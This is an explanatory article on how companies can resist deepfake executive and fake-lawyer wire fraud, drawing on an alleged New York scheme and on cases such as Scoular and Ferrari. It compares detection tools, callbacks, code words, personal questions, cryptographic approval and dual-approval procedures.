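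Intersec (2025), a security magazine, calls training vital but warns that it must not leave staff completely skeptical or paralyzed. Gallagher accepts that awareness alone is not enough. Shumaker's version of training seems more promising because it focuses on procedure. Staff would practice with simulated calls from fake executives and learn the exact steps for verifying and reporting a request. That training could work even if nobody got better at recognizing a cloned voice.

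Unlike people, detection software cannot be pressured into obeying a chief executive, and it can measure things that nobody can see or hear. Barrington and colleagues write that modern forensic techniques outperform people at distinguishing certain characteristics of real and fake voices, but that most of these techniques analyze recordings afterward and cannot protect someone during a call. Farid, a co-author, co-founded a company that develops detection technology, so this caution goes against his commercial interest.

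Some deepfake detectors are meant to work live. According to teiss, Intel claims 96% accuracy for FakeCatcher, which looks for the tiny changes in light that blood flow causes in a real face. Lighting, skin tone and make-up can all affect the result. Suppose the software is right 96% of the time about both genuine and fake calls, and a company uses it to scan every video call in a year, of which 10,000 are genuine and one is fake. It would probably catch the fake, but it would also raise about 400 false alarms, and staff might well start ignoring them. Scanning only the 200 or so calls that concern large payments would reduce the false alarms to a manageable number, about eight.

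Another method is to ask the person on camera to perform an action that may make a face swap fail, such as turning their head or covering part of their face with a hand. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested this method with six volunteers in 108 live sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 using a face swap. A sample of that size can help researchers choose which actions to request, but it cannot establish an error rate that a finance department could depend on. Even if a system made no mistakes in 36 genuine sessions, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 8%.

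Intersec's main objection to detection tools is that each improvement soon leads to a new way around it. *Verify the request, not the voice* similarly compares learning to spot fakes to a treadmill. Barrington and colleagues point out that criminals would also get around watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark audio as AI-generated, by moving to a service that does not add them.

An alarm from detection software or an uneasy employee is still a good reason to stop a payment, but a company should not treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to pay. If the supposed lawyers in the New York case spoke in their own voices, a perfect deepfake detector would have correctly classified those voices as human, which might have reassured the employee.

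## The fake lawyer and the demand for secrecy

Two commentators treat the supposed lawyer as central to the alleged fraud. Heaton writes that the lawyer matters more than the deepfake, and Brinsa writes that the lawyer's "best line" is a reason not to ask anyone.

Heaton argues that a fake lawyer does two things a fake boss cannot do alone. The lawyer looks like a second, independent authority, so the request seems to have already passed a professional check. The lawyer also gives the employee a reason to skip the company's own checks, because the deal is confidential and the employee must not mention it to the colleague who would normally approve the payment. Brinsa describes the same two effects from the employee's point of view. A lawyer who already knows about the deal seems to vouch for it, and once that lawyer has explained the need for secrecy, the employee might later have to justify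 asking for a second opinion.

The prosecution's account supports both points. ABC News quotes the US Attorney's Office as saying that Jacob Soall used a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", to seem like a real attorney. Woollacott reports that the script was also meant to persuade victims not to discuss the calls with fellow employees.

### Real names, an NDA and a script

The group allegedly used the names of real lawyers, so an online search would have seemed to confirm the story. A search would have exposed an invented lawyer, but it could not show whether the caller was the lawyer listed on the firm's website.

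The NDA made silence feel like a legal duty. In the New York example that Brinsa quotes, it came with the first email from the supposed chief executive, while Lewis writes that the fake attorneys had victims sign one. Both accounts could be true of different targets. A court would not normally enforce a promise that an impostor obtained by fraud, but an employee who believed in the deal had no reason to think about that.

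According to Brinsa, in one passage of the script the lawyer says that the law makes secrecy especially important because the target's shares trade publicly, and mentions insider trading. The lawyer then raises a question that a careful employee might ask, whether anyone else has signed an NDA. The lawyer says the chief executive expected the employee to ask this, and that the "answer is not yet".

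"Not yet" is a clever reply because it suggests an orderly process in which other people will join later, whereas a flat "no" might have sounded strange. Until then, even quietly asking a colleague would break the agreement. Brinsa points out that crediting the answer to the chief executive makes asking around feel like going behind the boss's back. The two impostors also support each other, since the fake chief executive introduces the lawyer, who then quotes the chief executive.

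The script is evidence of what the caller planned to say, but not of which lines worked. No published account includes an explanation from an employee who paid. The prosecution still has to prove that Soall used the script as alleged.

### An older method

Heaton may be right that the fake lawyer is a sign of what attackers do when they expect a company to verify payments, but the method is much older than voice cloning. The FBI's public warning *Business Email Compromise* (August 2015) described a newly identified version of the fraud in which callers or emailers claimed to be lawyers handling confidential or urgent matters. They pressed victims to act quickly or secretly, sometimes at the end of the working day or week. A later FBI warning, *Business E-mail Compromise*, listed "Business Executive and Attorney Impersonation" as one of its standard scenarios.

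The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found the same method in 2018 when it investigated nine public companies that had lost about $100 million to email fraud. According to Temple Law School's *SEC Special Report*, some of the fraudsters posed as executives and told mid-level finance staff to work with an outside attorney, who was copied on the email, on a foreign deal that they said was secret and urgent. They used the names of real attorneys and firms. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the supposed lawyers wrote from email domains such as "consultant.com", which no large law firm would use.

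These cases support the claim that a second impostor is useful to a fraudster, because criminals kept using one for more than a decade. They give weaker support to Heaton's further claim that fraudsters build a script around secrecy to get around a second approver. Prosecutors say the group typically targeted accounting staff with enough authority to approve a large wire. Some of them may not have needed a second approver, in which case secrecy would mainly have kept them from mentioning the request to a colleague. That could still have determined whether the fraud succeeded, since a colleague who had not been on the call might have found the story odd.

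### What makes a confirmation independent

A confirmation is independent when it comes from someone the requester did not choose or control, and the employee reached that person through a channel the requester did not start or supply. A lawyer the requester introduces fails this test, even if the lawyer sounds knowledgeable and has a name that checks out.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company receives 200 requests to pay for a secret deal, 100 genuine and 100 fraudulent, and each time the employee asks a lawyer whether the deal is real. Lawyers whom the employee reaches independently confirm 95 of the genuine deals, with the other five unavailable or unwilling to talk, and mistakenly confirm one of the frauds. Lawyers supplied by the caller also confirm 95 of the genuine deals, but they confirm all 100 frauds, because in those cases the lawyer is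 part of the fraud.

| How the employee reached the lawyer | Genuine deals confirmed | Frauds confirmed | Chance that a confirmed deal is a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 95 | 1 | 1 in 96, about 1% |
| Through the caller | 95 | 100 | 100 in 195, about 51% |

Independent confirmation cuts the chance of fraud from 50% to about 1%. Confirmation through the supplied contact raises it slightly, because a fake lawyer always confirms. The employee may feel much safer after that call even though the risk hasn't fallen.

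The result does not depend on starting at even odds. If only one request in ten were fraudulent, an independent confirmation would reduce the chance of fraud to about 0.1%, while a supplied one would leave it at about 10.5%. The result depends more on the 1% error rate. A lawyer reached independently could instead wrongly confirm 10% of frauds, perhaps by confusing the request with a real deal for the same client. At even starting odds, a confirmed deal would then still have a 9.5% chance of being a fraud, which is far too high for a multimillion-dollar wire.

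A case similar to the second row of the table occurred at Scoular, a commodities company in Omaha, Nebraska, in June 2014. The controller, who ran its accounts, received emails from someone posing as the chief executive about buying a Chinese company. Nextgov's *Commodities Trading Firm Wires $17.2 Million to Phishing Scammer* (2015) quotes an email in which the sender claimed the SEC was supervising the deal and told the controller to discuss it only through that email address, so as not to break SEC rules. The controller was to get the payment details from a named employee of the company's accounting firm.

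Both that employee and the firm, KPMG, were real. According to CIO's *Omaha's Scoular Co. loses $17 million after spearphishing attack*, someone giving the employee's name answered the phone number in the email. JD Supra adds that the supposed chief executive had provided the number so that the controller could verify the wire information. The fraudsters therefore controlled the confirmation that the controller sought. The controller sent $780,000, then $7 million the next day and $9.4 million three days after that. Scoular was in fact discussing an expansion in China, which made the story more believable.

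### What the rules on deal secrecy allow

Real acquisitions are secret too, which is a serious objection to treating secrecy as suspicious. News of a takeover can sharply raise the target's share price, so people who learn of one early can make money illegally. In Boston in 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against 30 people, including corporate attorneys, over an alleged decade-long scheme to steal confidential information about nearly 30 deals from leading law firms and trade on it. Because insider trading is a real crime, a well-trained employee may be more likely to obey a lawyer who warns about it.

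However, the rules are less strict than the script implied. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation generally bans people from disclosing inside information, but it allows disclosure in the normal exercise of their job, profession or duties. Roughly speaking, inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of a security such as a share. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

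The exception is narrow. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the same exception in an earlier law, held that a disclosure must be closely linked to the person's job and strictly necessary for it. Telling a colleague whose approval the payment needs should pass that test, because the employee cannot do the job without that approval, but telling a curious friend in another department would fail it. A written company rule that requires two approvers therefore strengthens the legal case for telling the second approver.

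The regulation is also designed for deals that several people know about. Listed companies must keep a list of those with access to inside information and take reasonable steps to have them acknowledge their legal duties in writing. This may be one reason an NDA in an employee's inbox seems normal. It also means a genuine executive can add an approver to the list. Britain's Takeover Code, which governs bids for many public companies, similarly allows people to share secret information about a possible offer if doing so is necessary and the recipient knows to keep it secret.

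American law leads to much the same result through different rules. A person is generally liable for tipping someone off only if they breach a duty for personal benefit, and an employee who asks a colleague to approve a payment is not doing that. Regulation Fair Disclosure restricts what public companies may selectively tell investors and market professionals, but it does not stop an employee from telling a colleague who needs the information for work. Contracts can be stricter than the law, though confidentiality agreements between companies usually let each side tell employees who need to know.

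The approver may need to know only the amount, the receiving account and a code name for the deal, provided that they can confirm with the real chief executive or the company's head of legal that the payment is authorized. These details are not enough to judge whether the acquisition is wise, but that is not the purpose of the check.

Some of the securities law that the fraudsters invoked weighs against their demand for secrecy. US public companies must have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorization, so letting a stranger's demand for secrecy override those controls would weaken a safeguard the law requires. The SEC acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018), that being deceived is not automatically a violation, and it took no enforcement action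 against the nine companies. Temple Law School's article nevertheless predicted that companies without suitable controls would probably face penalties in future.

### Whether a secret deal can ever skip a check

Heaton recommends a written rule that "confidential never means unchecked", so that even the most sensitive deal goes through the company's usual approval process. Heaton argues that a real director is free to tell the second approver about the deal, and that only a fraudster has to hide it.

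The first half of that argument fits the disclosure rules, but the second half is too strong. A genuine chief executive might have good reason to exclude a particular approver, such as someone who owns shares in the target, might lose their job in the merger, or has leaked before. The company can solve this by naming a substitute in advance, such as the head of legal, who would often know about an acquisition anyway. The rule then requires approval from someone who was not on the call, but that doesn't have to be one particular person.

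Each extra person who knows about a deal could leak it, and the Boston charges are a reminder that trusted professionals may be the ones who leak. But adding one approver to a group that already includes executives, lawyers and bankers probably increases the risk very little, and the approver can work from a code name.

The rule would also give the employee a reply when the lawyer says that nobody else has signed an NDA yet. The employee can say that company policy requires one more person and ask which approver to include. A real executive can name one, but an impostor has to argue against a written policy, which is harder than exploiting an employee's uncertainty about what secrecy requires.

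A written policy is not enough, though. The nine companies that the SEC investigated already had different authorization levels for payments and required management to approve outgoing wires. According to Temple Law School, the critical flaw was that employees thought they could satisfy these controls through electronic communications alone. One company made more than 14 payments, totaling over $45 million, to someone posing as an executive. A fraudster could get around Heaton's rule in the same way, by claiming that the second approver already knows and forwarding a fake email as proof, so the employee has to contact the approver directly.

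### Finding the lawyer without the caller's help

Heaton also advises companies never to trust a third party introduced by the supposed boss. The employee should find the firm's number on its own website or, for a solicitor in England and Wales, on the Solicitors Regulation Authority's register, and then call the switchboard. In 2015 the FBI was already telling businesses to confirm transfers using numbers they previously knew, not numbers in the request. Scoular could probably have done that, since KPMG was its own accounting firm. A company that has never dealt with the law firm has no such number, so Heaton's advice to look one up is useful.

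The employee should speak to the lawyer and ask whether they are working on this deal and made the earlier call. If a receptionist confirms only that the lawyer works at the firm, the employee has learned nothing beyond what the web search showed. If the caller was an impostor, the real lawyer will probably know nothing about the deal or the call and will have good reason to say so.

A genuine lawyer may refuse to answer, because lawyers must keep clients' affairs confidential and cannot be sure who is asking. The check would then be less conclusive but still useful. Suppose, in the illustrative calculation, that lawyers contacted independently confirmed only half of the genuine deals. A confirmation would still reduce the chance of fraud from 50% to about 2%, but without one the chance would be 66% instead of 95%. The company's head of legal could often resolve the doubt, because a firm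 that really is acting for the company should be willing to talk to the company's own lawyer.

Timing can also make this check difficult. Soall allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers, and the New York bank's employee was to arrange a call for later the same day. By early afternoon in New York, a London firm's switchboard may be about to close. Once it closes, the check works only if the payment can wait until the firm reopens.

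Even a real lawyer who confirms that a deal exists cannot authorize the company's payment, so the employee still has to call back the chief executive. The bank details also need separate confirmation. When solicitors handle the money, as in property purchases and acquisitions, Heaton suggests asking the firm at the outset to confirm in writing that it will never change its bank details by email or phone. The client should then call the firm, again on a number found independently, before sending any money.

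The legal profession has said little in the coverage of the case. Li, writing for the American Bar Association's magazine, quotes no response from the association or from any firm whose lawyers' names the group allegedly used, and does not identify the firms. Each firm could make it easier for employees to check by publishing a number they can call to ask whether one of its lawyers really contacted them.

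## Checking a request through a separate channel

An employee can check a request that appears to come from a chief executive in much the same way as one from a law firm, by using a separate channel. This means a channel that the requester did not start or supply. Brinsa, Heaton and Shelton have all recommended some version of this. It is unclear from press accounts whether any employee who paid in the alleged New York scheme tried it first, so the case is not evidence of how often it works. The argument for it is based on how phone calls and messages reach people.

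### How a callback works

The usual method is a callback, which has four steps.

1. The employee ends the contact by hanging up or, if the request came in writing, by not replying. A caller who stays on the line can keep applying pressure.
2. The employee takes the supposed requester's number from records the company held before the request arrived, such as the staff directory. A number in the email or on the phone's display does not count.
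3. The employee calls that number and speaks to the supposed requester. If the call goes to voicemail and the "boss" rings back five minutes later, that is another incoming call, and the employee has to dial again.
4. The employee asks the requester to describe the payment, including the amount and the recipient. "Which payment did you ask me to make?" is a better question than "Is the payment all right?", because a busy executive might say yes while thinking of a different deal.

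An incoming call is weak evidence of the caller's identity, because the caller controls nearly everything about it. The FBI warned in July 2026 that scammers combine AI-generated video with caller ID spoofing, which makes a false number appear on the recipient's phone. It also said scammers generate video for live chats with supposed company executives.

When the employee dials a number, the phone company connects the call to whoever holds that line, so an impostor cannot answer without first taking control of it. The employee might hear the same voice on both calls, but the second is much better evidence because of where the call went. Copying the voice may take very little work. Shumaker quotes Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, as saying three to five seconds of audio is enough. But taking over the executive's phone line requires a separate attack on that particular person.

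### Three versions of the advice

In *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, Brinsa recommends hanging up and calling the chief executive "at a number the company already has." Even if the deal is real, Brinsa adds, someone who was not on the original call should confirm the receiving account using information the callers did not supply. This second check is useful because a chief executive can confirm a deal but may not know the other side's bank details, and a fraudster could insert a false account number into a genuine transaction.

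Heaton tells staff to call back about any urgent or unusual payment request, using a number from the company's own records and never one from the call or email. They must do this before making a large, urgent, first-time payment, whether or not they feel uneasy about the request.

In July 2025, 16 months before prosecutors announced the indictment, Shelton wrote for the Freedom of the Press Foundation about an impostor who had used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, by voice and text on the messaging app Signal. Shelton advised readers who hear from someone claiming to be their boss to contact the boss "wherever you normally talk".

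A freelance journalist with no staff directory can follow that advice. It is looser than Brinsa's or Heaton's, because the usual place might be email or a chat app, which a fraudster can break into. Someone moving millions of dollars should normally phone the executive or walk to their office.

Phishing means impersonating someone trustworthy to get a person to hand over a password or do something else against their interests. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* column from August 2026, Shelton accepts that AI makes phishing more effective and widespread but holds that the defenses remain largely the same. The callback is a good example of such a defense because it works equally well however convincing the fake is.

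### How a callback can fail

The number in the company's records may be wrong. An attacker could get into the staff directory and replace the chief executive's number, but it would be easier to pose as the executive, message an employee about a new mobile number, and request the payment a few weeks later. An employee who had saved the new number would call the fraudster back and think the check had succeeded.

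Companies can guard against this by treating a new phone number as cautiously as new bank details. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* (2018) asks companies to verify changes to contact information as well as to invoices and deposit details. Ulster Bank advises businesses not to change contact details until they are certain the request is genuine. Calling the new number would prove nothing, so the employee has to check through the old number or in person.

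An attacker can also hijack a correct number. In a SIM swap, the attacker persuades a mobile phone company to move someone's number to a SIM card the attacker holds, so the callback reaches the attacker. Voice cloning makes this harder to detect, because an employee who would probably once have heard a stranger might now hear the boss's voice confirming the payment.

A SIM swap takes work for each target, and it cuts off the owner's phone, so the owner may notice within hours. It would not suit a group approaching thousands of companies by email, but it could be worthwhile for a single payment of $5 million. For payments that large, the company could require a second way to reach the executive, such as an office landline or an assistant who can find them in person.

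On some British landlines, hanging up did not end a call straight away if the caller stayed on the line. Fraudsters would play a recorded dial tone, wait for the victim to dial the bank's number, and then answer as the bank. Calling back from a different phone avoids this.

Chat and email accounts are probably easier to hijack than phone lines. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who move a conversation to an encrypted app almost immediately and may then ask for an authentication code. The right code lets them take over the victim's account or copy the victim's contacts. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Fortune (2025) that impostors had used deepfakes of senior officials to get into personal accounts.

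The main weakness of Shelton's advice to use the normal place is that an attacker may have broken into the boss's real account and sent the request from there, in which case a reply to that account would reach the attacker. The fraudsters in the Ohio case operated from inside victims' email, so an email asking "Is this really you?" could have gone to them.

The most common problem may be that the executive does not answer. Fraudsters can make this more likely by choosing a day when the chief executive is giving a speech or on a long flight, and can explain it in advance by saying that the boss will be in meetings all afternoon. Brinsa and Heaton both say the payment should wait. That is the right default, since a real deal can usually survive a few hours' delay and a wire to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. But a company that has not named a substitute for the executive will sometimes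 miss a genuine deadline, and staff may then start making exceptions.

### Code words

Heaton also suggests a code word, a simple phrase known to the directors and the finance team. If a caller who sounds like a senior executive makes an unexpected request, the employee asks for the code word. Unlike a callback, this takes a few seconds and works when the executive is traveling and using a borrowed phone.

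A code word works only if it stays secret. Heaton's rule that nobody should ever write it in an email guards against an attacker reading the company's messages. The rule should also cover chat, shared documents and the automatic transcripts that many companies now make of video meetings, since the meeting where directors agree on the word might itself be transcribed.

The word is also more likely to leak if more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 2% chance of letting it slip in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 8% with four people and about 22% with 12. A company should therefore keep the group small and change the word when someone leaves.

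An impostor can also get the code word by calling the chief executive and posing as an accountant who needs it to check a payment. The executive gives it, thinking the accountant is following the rules. The impostor then calls the real accountant, poses as the chief executive, and repeats the word. Voice cloning makes both calls easier. Executives can prevent this by giving the word only on calls they made themselves, and the company should replace it after any suspicious contact.

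Even a word that stays secret shows only that the caller belongs to the group that knows it or learned it from a member, not which member is calling or whether that person is authorized to order the payment. The FBI's 2025 announcement recommends a secret word for families, where the group is small and the usual question is whether a relative is really in trouble. A company that adopts one should use it to reject impostors quickly and still call back before making a large payment.

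### Personal questions and the Ferrari call

A personal question relies on a memory the two people share, so they do not have to agree on anything in advance. The best-known example comes from the Italian carmaker Ferrari. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases its account on unnamed people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment.

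In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign an NDA from "our lawyer", and asked for the "utmost discretion". The sender also claimed that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal. The approach resembles the one prosecutors describe in New York, but that does not show that the two cases are connected.

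The messages did not come from Vigna's usual business number, and the profile picture was different. Someone then phoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems related to China and required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

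The executive became suspicious and noticed that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. He apologized, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The book was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits this simple question with preventing a potentially major loss. That may overstate its role, because the executive already distrusted the caller and might have refused anyway. The question did give him a quick way to settle the matter without accusing his boss of being a criminal. The Arup employee also had doubts but accepted the fraudsters' reassurance instead of setting a test, as the Ferrari executive did.

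It was also a good question because the recommendation was recent, probably known to few people, and hard to guess. If Vigna had praised the book in an interview or on social media, the answer would have been online. An attacker who could read the two men's messages might have known it too.

*Protect your business online*, a guide for companies in Northern Ireland, gives a worse example, "simple questions only the real person would know". Simple questions often have few plausible answers. If an employee asks which of four directors attended last week's meeting, an impostor who guesses has a one in four chance of being right, so a group that faced that question at 20 companies would pass at about five.

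Shumaker recommends that IT help desks move beyond standard knowledge questions, and passes on experts' suggestion to ask what someone had for dinner the night before. The answer is hard to find online, but a help desk worker who doesn't already know it can't tell an impostor's answer from the real executive's.

A more general limit is that personal questions require shared knowledge. The Ferrari executive evidently talked to Vigna about books, but an accountant who has never spoken with the chief executive has nothing to ask about. The method therefore works best for senior staff who know the boss well, and it should not be a company's only check. In ITPro's *Preventing deepfake attacks*, Jon Renshaw of the security company NCC Group recommends personal questions but also advises calling a trusted number.

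A real executive may forget what they recommended last week, so a wrong answer does not prove fraud. If the caller gives a wrong answer or angrily refuses to answer, the employee should hang up and call the executive back.

### Official guidance

Official advice agrees with the commentators about separate channels, but its wording varies. FBI (2024) guidance recommends "secondary channels and/or two-factor authentication" to verify requests to change account information. Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code. FBI's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* adds that companies should check with the intended recipient of the money.

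In 2024 guidance produced with the National Crime Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks organizations to verify important email requests by another method, such as a text message, a phone call, an account login, post, or a meeting in person. The guidance is about email and does not cover cloned voices.

A "secondary" channel or "another method" may still lead back to the fraudsters. Those who targeted Scoular supplied a phone number along with their emails, so a controller who called it would have reached them. Truță (2026), in *The Deepfake Boss Scam*, describes a similar problem at a multinational company in Singapore. A finance executive received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer, then joined a video meeting with what appeared to be several senior colleagues and a lawyer. The fraudsters had initiated both the message and the meeting. The executive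 sent about 670,000 Singapore dollars (roughly US$500,000), which the authorities later recovered.

Other official advice is more precise. In a 2025 announcement, the FBI tells people to find the person's phone number independently and call it. If someone they know uses a new number or platform, the FBI advises verifying it through one they have already confirmed. In a campaign against invoice fraud, the UK's National Crime Agency tells businesses to call the supplier on a "previously used phone number" before transferring money. British companies would therefore do better to combine the two agencies' advice than to rely on the National Cyber Security Centre's list alone.

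In its 2025 announcement, the FBI also advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a real call from a cloned voice, but warns that the two "can sound nearly identical". An employee who relies heavily on tone and word choice might skip the callback, which is the stronger check. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, reported in 2026 that scammers were calling employees with a clone of their boss's voice, and that fake video of the boss was still rare. Guidance written only for email therefore looks incomplete.

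The table compares how Brinsa, Heaton and the official guidance deal with the main failures.

| Failure | Brinsa and Heaton | Official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered contact directory | Not addressed | FBI: verify changes to contact information |
| Hijacked phone number | Not addressed | National Cyber Security Centre: post or a meeting in person would avoid the phone |
| Hijacked email or chat account | Both use the phone for the check | FBI: call an independently identified number, and never share authentication codes |
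| Leaked code word | Heaton: never write it in email | FBI recommends a family word but does not discuss leaks |
| Personal answer available online | Neither recommends personal questions | The Northern Ireland guide recommends them without this warning |
| Executive cannot be reached | Both hold the payment | National Crime Agency: do not pay until satisfied |

Brinsa and Heaton mostly deal with an impostor who controls only their own calls and messages. That is a reasonable response to the New York allegations, since published accounts describe no hacking. A company worried about a fraud like the one in Ohio also has to protect its directory and its executives' accounts.

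### Approving payments with a security key

Callbacks, code words and personal questions all require someone to judge an answer. A company can rely less on that judgment by requiring the chief executive to approve the payment cryptographically. Brinsa and Heaton do not discuss this option.

A security key is a small device that stores a secret number, called a private key, and never reveals it. The payment system holds a matching public key. When a payment needs approval, the system sends the device a one-time challenge, and the executive unlocks the device with a PIN or fingerprint. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the system checks this digital signature against the public key. Even someone who can imitate the executive perfectly cannot produce a valid signature without the device.

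The executive's signature should cover the amount and the receiving account, so that changing either one invalidates it. A signature used only to log in identifies the user, but an attacker who has taken over the computer could still change the payment afterward. For many online payments, European Union rules similarly require an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, though some secure corporate payment systems are exempt.

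Requiring a security key signature would have helped in the alleged New York scheme only if the signature had to come from the executive who was supposedly making the request. The alleged targets were typically accounting staff with enough authority to approve a large wire. An employee who was convinced that the deal was real would have willingly used their own key, and the payment could have gone out with a valid signature. If the system requires the executive's signature, the company can tell staff that a phone call never authorizes a payment, whoever seems to be calling.

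A person can also give a valid signature to a transfer they didn't intend. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page that its staff used to approve transfers. The staff gave genuine signatures with hardware devices, but the page showed them an ordinary transfer while they were approving a different one. A trustworthy display of the amount and the account is therefore as important as the signing key.

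Fraudsters may also deceive the executive. Truță recounts a 2019 case in which the chief executive of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier because he believed he was talking to the head of his company's German parent. A security key would only have proved that he had approved the payment, which he had. Preventing the loss would have required a signature from the German parent or a callback to it.

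Cryptography can also authenticate the call itself. In *5 FTSE 100 companies have suffered impersonation-based (deepfake) frauds already this year*, Armour Comms recommends secure communications software that uses identity-based encryption, a product in which it has a commercial interest. In these systems, a central service issues each user a secret key tied to an identifier, such as a phone number, so an outsider cannot easily appear as a known contact. One of its examples is a hoax video call to David Cameron, then the British foreign secretary, from someone posing as the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko, whom Cameron had met many times. The software can protect a call only if both people already use it, as Cameron and Poroshenko would have had to. An authenticated call also shows only whose account is calling, so a company would still have to establish whether that person could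 order the payment.

Approval with a security key is probably the best of these methods for a company that often makes large payments, because it does not depend on a phone line or a shared secret that someone can repeat. A small company that rarely sends large wires may get most of the benefit from callbacks, which need no new equipment. Companies that use keys will still need callbacks occasionally, because people lose their keys. A fraudster could call the IT help desk in the chief executive's voice, claim to have lost the key, and ask to register a new one. Shumaker advises help desks to require a ticket and a manager's approval for executives' requests, and the help desk should also call the executive back before it registers the replacement.

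## Splitting payment approval and protecting staff who delay

A callback protects a company only if the employee who took the call makes one, and a good impostor spends much of the conversation trying to prevent that. Some of the commentary therefore looks at what others in the company can do after that employee has agreed to the request.

### Two banks and one stopped wire

In *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, Brinsa compares two banks in the indictment. The group allegedly deceived an employee at a New York investment bank into authorizing about $2.85 million, but the back office, which processes payments, stopped the wire. A month later, prosecutors say, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million in the same way. Brinsa argues that the deception worked on its target at both banks, but in New York the staff who handled the payment next stopped it.

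Kapko's CyberScoop article counts the New York payment as a loss, which is probably a mistake, because Brinsa and Edelson both contradict it. Bot Mutiny counts six victims in the Justice Department's press release, and ABC News attributes the same six losses to the indictment. None of the six is in New York, but ABC News adds that there were other victims, so the firm's absence proves little by itself. CyberScoop has updated its article with a statement from Sheetrit's lawyers and has left the New York figure unchanged.

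The comparison cannot show which control worked. According to Brinsa, the filing gives the back office half a sentence and does not explain why it stepped in. A rule may have required a second approval, or software may have flagged a first payment to an unfamiliar account. Someone in operations may have called the chief executive, or may already have known that the bank was not buying anything, which would mostly be luck. Each explanation would suggest a different lesson.

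Even less is public about the Rhode Island bank. It may have had no one in a position to stop the wire, or its back office may have looked at the payment and released it. In the second case, the two banks had similar controls but different results.

The New York case shows that a company can still keep its money after a fraudster has completely convinced the person with authority to send it. The summary of *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* raises the question of who at other companies can still hold a wire once that person has approved it.

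### How dual approval works

Dual approval requires two people to approve a payment before it goes out. Prosecutors say the group looked for employees who could approve a large wire on their own. A company that applies dual approval to large wires has no such employees, so a fraudster has to deceive two people or persuade one to mislead the other.

Heaton recommends two named approvers for any first payment to a new account and for any change to a payee's bank details. One of the two must not have taken the original request. Heaton would apply the same rule to changes to the list of approvers. Otherwise, an impostor could ask a deceived employee to add an accomplice to the list.

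Limiting the rule to new accounts and changed details keeps the number of checks small, so approvers have time to do them properly. But a fraudster could request a small payment first to get an account onto the list of known payees, then request much larger sums that need only one approval. A company can prevent this by also requiring two approvals for payments above a set amount, even to known payees.

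Heaton's condition does not guarantee Brinsa's separate check, in which someone confirms the receiving account using information the callers did not supply. An approver who never spoke to the callers might still compare the payment form with the lawyer's email, and the two will match even if the lawyer is an impostor.

### One payment under these rules

Suppose an accountant gets a call from someone who sounds like the chief executive, and then one from someone claiming to be a lawyer. The lawyer asks the accountant to send $4 million to a bank in Portugal as the deposit on a secret acquisition. The company follows both Heaton's rule and Brinsa's.

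1. The accountant enters the payment. The payment system holds it because the company has never paid that account.
2. The accountant calls the chief executive back on the number in the staff directory.
3. The request goes to the company's treasurer, who has spoken to neither caller. The treasurer asks the chief executive or the head of legal whether the company owes this money.
4. The treasurer finds the seller's phone number independently and asks the seller to read out its account details.
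5. The treasurer compares the seller's answer with the payment form and releases the money only if they match.

If the whole deal is invented, the accountant should discover this at step 2, unless the lawyer has convinced the accountant that calling anyone would break the NDA. In that case, the treasurer has another chance to catch the fraud at step 3, and the supposed seller will know nothing about a deposit at step 4.

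Step 4 matters most when the deal is real but the bank details are false, because the chief executive would truthfully confirm the deal at steps 2 and 3.

### How two approvals can fail

The procedure fails if both approvers rely on the same call. The accountant might tell the treasurer, "I've spoken to the chief executive and the lawyer, and it's fine." If the treasurer accepts that, both approvals rest on the same evidence, which the fraudsters supplied. The result would be the same if the treasurer joined the video call. A demand for secrecy makes this failure more likely because it gives the accountant a reason to withhold the details the treasurer would need to check.

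Splitting approval also fails if the second person approves by routine. Someone who clears 60 payments in a morning may check only that each form is complete. In one case reported in AFP (2026), the annual payments fraud survey of the Association for Financial Professionals (a US body for corporate finance staff), a scammer took over a vendor's email account and sent fake invoices. The company processed them "in the normal way with all approval steps", and staff entered the scammer's new bank details into the system before the treasury department could confirm them.

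Some invented numbers show how much these failures matter. Suppose an approver who checks a payment properly misses a fraud 20% of the time.

| What the second approver does | Chance that the fraud gets through |
|---|---|
| Checks every payment independently | 4% |
| Checks one payment in five and approves the rest by routine | about 17% |
| Accepts the first approver's account of the call | 20% |

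If the checks are independent, both people miss the fraud 4% of the time (20% of 20%). In the bottom row, the second approval adds no protection. The middle row is probably closer to what happens in ordinary offices, and its result is nearly as bad as the bottom row's.

Dual approval can make a company less safe if it makes the first approver careless. Suppose the accountant relies on the treasurer's review and starts missing half of all frauds. If the treasurer checks only one payment in five, about 42% of frauds get through, twice as many as with one careful approver and no treasurer. A company can reduce this risk by requiring the treasurer to record whom they contacted, on what number, and what that person said.

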